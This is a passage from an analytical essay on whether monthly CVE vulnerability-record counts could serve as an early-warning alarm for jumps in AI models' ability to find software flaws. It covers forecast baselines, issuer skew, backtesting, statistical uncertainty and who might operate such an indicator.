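The two forecasts probably came from different models. Gamblin's figure is the sum of twelve monthly forecasts from a model trained on data from 2024 and 2025. FIRST describes its own as a new statistical model, designed more to show the range of possible outcomes than to get a single number right. Gamblin doesn't mention the median of 59,427 in the update, so this explanation is a guess.

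Others then mixed up the two baselines. In June FIRST announced that the count had exceeded "February's already-record projections by 46%", although 43,757 would not have been a record. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reported the 46% excess together with the 59,427 median.

FIRST's median is the better baseline because it roughly continues the existing trend. If the count had kept growing by 21% a year, as it did in 2025, issuers would have published about 19,300 records by the end of April. The actual number was only 5% higher, so most of the 46% came from a forecast that was too low.

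The April alarm would also have depended heavily on one issuer. GitHub published 3,528 more records than in the same months of 2025, about 81% of the catalogue's net increase. Without GitHub, the total grew by only 5%. The cumulative sum, measured against year-earlier counts, would have reached 3,418 by April. Removing GitHub's increase, assuming it was spread evenly over the four months, would have lowered the sum to about 1,200, half the threshold.

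An operator could not have told from the alarm how many of GitHub's additional records described old flaws. The right response would have been to ask GitHub for its incoming reports before telling anyone that AI had improved.

A panel that leaves out the records GitHub writes for other projects would have avoided the problem. In April, the number of severe flaws from Epoch AI's 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 average. The rule would have raised an alarm by early May if the panel's monthly counts normally vary by less than about 30% of their average. By then, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, and open-source maintainers had been describing better reports for a month.

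### Forecasts that the surge overtook

FIRST's past forecasts show how hard it is to say what a normal year looks like. Its 2024 forecast was more than 6,000 CVE records too low, according to *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers* (Quinn, 2026). For 2025, it predicted between 41,000 and 50,000 records. FIRST counted 49,972, at the top of that range, according to *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (Computer Weekly, 2026).

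FIRST then widened its range. For 2026 it gave a 90% chance that the total would fall between 30,012 and 117,673. Each end differs from the median by a factor of 1.98, so FIRST in effect considered a total of twice the median about as likely as a total of half. A range this wide may reflect real uncertainty, but it can't serve as an alarm, because the count could double from one year to the next and stay inside it.

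The 2026 count is nevertheless about to exceed the interval's upper bound of 117,673. Epoch AI's data show 109,348 records by 5 December, and at November's pace the total will pass the bound around 20 December.

The revised forecast lasted only a few months. In May, Gamblin fitted a new model to the daily counts through April, using exponential smoothing, which gives the most recent days the most weight. The model projected 65,632 records for the year, and FIRST announced a forecast of about 66,000 on 15 June.

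| Month of 2026 | Gamblin's May forecast | Records published | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 5,326 | 6,824 | 28% |
| June | 5,498 | 7,815 | 42% |
| July | 5,761 | 9,756 | 69% |
| August | 5,499 | 12,252 | 123% |
| September | 5,736 | 14,922 | 160% |
| October | 5,784 | 17,001 | 194% |
| November | 5,593 | 17,223 | 208% |

The May total was already 28% above the model's forecast when FIRST made its announcement. The year's CVE count passed 66,000 in mid-September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026), and 100,000 by mid-November.

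CVE forecasts can be very accurate when little is changing. *CVE Forecast*, an automated project, produces new forecasts every night, including separate ones for more than 120 issuers. SC Media reported that the project's best model had an average error of 4.8%, or 196 records a month, which implies that issuers were publishing only about 4,100 a month at the time.

In February, FIRST promised quarterly updates, but its news feed from late March to mid-November lists only one, in June. Forecasters could instead update after events, such as a developer releasing a much better model or giving more people access to an existing one. This would help security teams plan their work, but the updated forecast would be a poor baseline for an alarm because it would already include the rise that the alarm should detect. The operator would need a second forecast that ignored the event.

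### A fair test on past data

A simple version of the rule can be run on earlier years. The expected count for each month is the count a year earlier, increased by the previous year's growth rate. The allowance and threshold are again half a standard deviation and four standard deviations, calculated from the previous year's monthly totals. Epoch AI's data then give these results for all CVE records:

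| Year | Growth assumed | Month that triggers the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15% | April |
| 2025 | 40% | None |
| 2026 | 20% | May |

The 2024 alarm was false, because AI agents did not find unknown flaws in real software until October of that year. The Linux kernel project's new numbering policy probably explains much of the rise. Because the count grew by 40% in 2024, the baseline for 2025 rose by another 40%, and the rule would have missed even a considerable surge that year. If the XBOW agent's bounty results of June 2025 count as a capability jump, the rule missed it.

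The same rule applied only to high and critical flaws triggers on the April 2026 data, a month earlier. But analysts can't test this version properly on earlier years, because the share of records without a severity score fell from 41% in August 2023 to less than 6% by April 2024. The number of severe flaws seemed to rise sharply partly because more records had scores.

Anyone who designs a rule now has already seen the surge, so the rule's success in 2026 is weak evidence that it works. A stricter test would use the CVE List's public change history. The operator would first publish the rules and the code, then rebuild the list as it stood at the end of each past month. Each month's calculation could use only the records, scores and panel members known by then.

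Using the old copies would make little difference to the totals. Epoch AI's 21 November version has 17,004 records for October, and its 5 December version has 17,001. Severity scores and the choice of panel change more.

Someone who hasn't seen the alarms should draw up the list of capability jumps. The test also needs a rule, set in advance, for how close to a jump an alarm must come to count as a success. Suppose there are two jumps a year and any alarm within a four-month window around each one counts. The windows then cover eight months of the year, so an alarm on a random date would count as a success two times out of three. Alarms outside the windows are false alarms, and jumps with no alarm in their window are misses.

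Even if the indicator caught every jump, a handful of them could not establish how much warning it gives. Suppose it preceded three jumps by one, three and five months. The average lead is three months and the standard deviation is two, so the 95% confidence interval for the true average is

3 ± 4.3 × 2/√3 ≈ 3 ± 5 months.

The indicator's estimated lead time ranges from two months late to eight months early. With ten capability jumps and the same spread, the range would narrow to about 1.6 to 4.4 months early. But at one or two jumps a year, collecting ten would take at least five years. AI and disclosure practices would change considerably by then, so the early cases might no longer apply.

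The rate of false alarms is just as uncertain. One false alarm in three years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than one a century to almost two a year. More historical data would help, since every month without a jump tests whether the indicator gives a false alarm.

### Who could run it

The calculations would be easy to run, as *CVE Forecast*'s nightly updates show. Keeping track of new issuers, policy changes and access to models would be difficult, as would sticking to the rules when the result is embarrassing.

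The CVE Program has the records, but it relies on cooperation from the issuers it would be monitoring. FIRST has more experience forecasting CVE counts, and its *vuln4cast* project publishes the code for earlier quarterly and yearly models, so outsiders can check and improve them. Epoch AI is probably the best candidate to run the public part of the indicator. It already maintains a panel with downloadable data and has an index of security benchmarks for comparison. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute could collect confidential information from developers, including the date they first had each model.

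Developers could improve the indicator without revealing any flaws. Most usefully, they could publish how many confirmed flaws a new model and its predecessor each find in the same code with the same budget. They could also publish how much code they scan each month, how many outside organisations have access and when each gained it. A developer worried about competitors could give these figures to the government body immediately and publish them six months later. The delayed figures would give the public no early warning, but analysts would have better dates for testing the indicator.

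Publishing an alarm would change the data, because news coverage would encourage more people to look for flaws. The count might then keep rising even if the models had stopped improving, so the operator should treat data from the months after an alarm as weaker evidence. Some vendors might also combine several flaws in one record to avoid attention, and AI companies might credit their models with finding flaws that people had mostly found. A second panel with secret members would make some of this easier to notice. If the published panel's results changed and the secret panel's didn't, vendors might be reacting to the indicator.

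Other distortions are predictable. For example, Anthropic's shorter disclosure limits will tend to push up the counts for February and March 2027. An operator who announces in January how they will adjust for this can discount an alarm in those months without appearing to explain away an unwelcome result.
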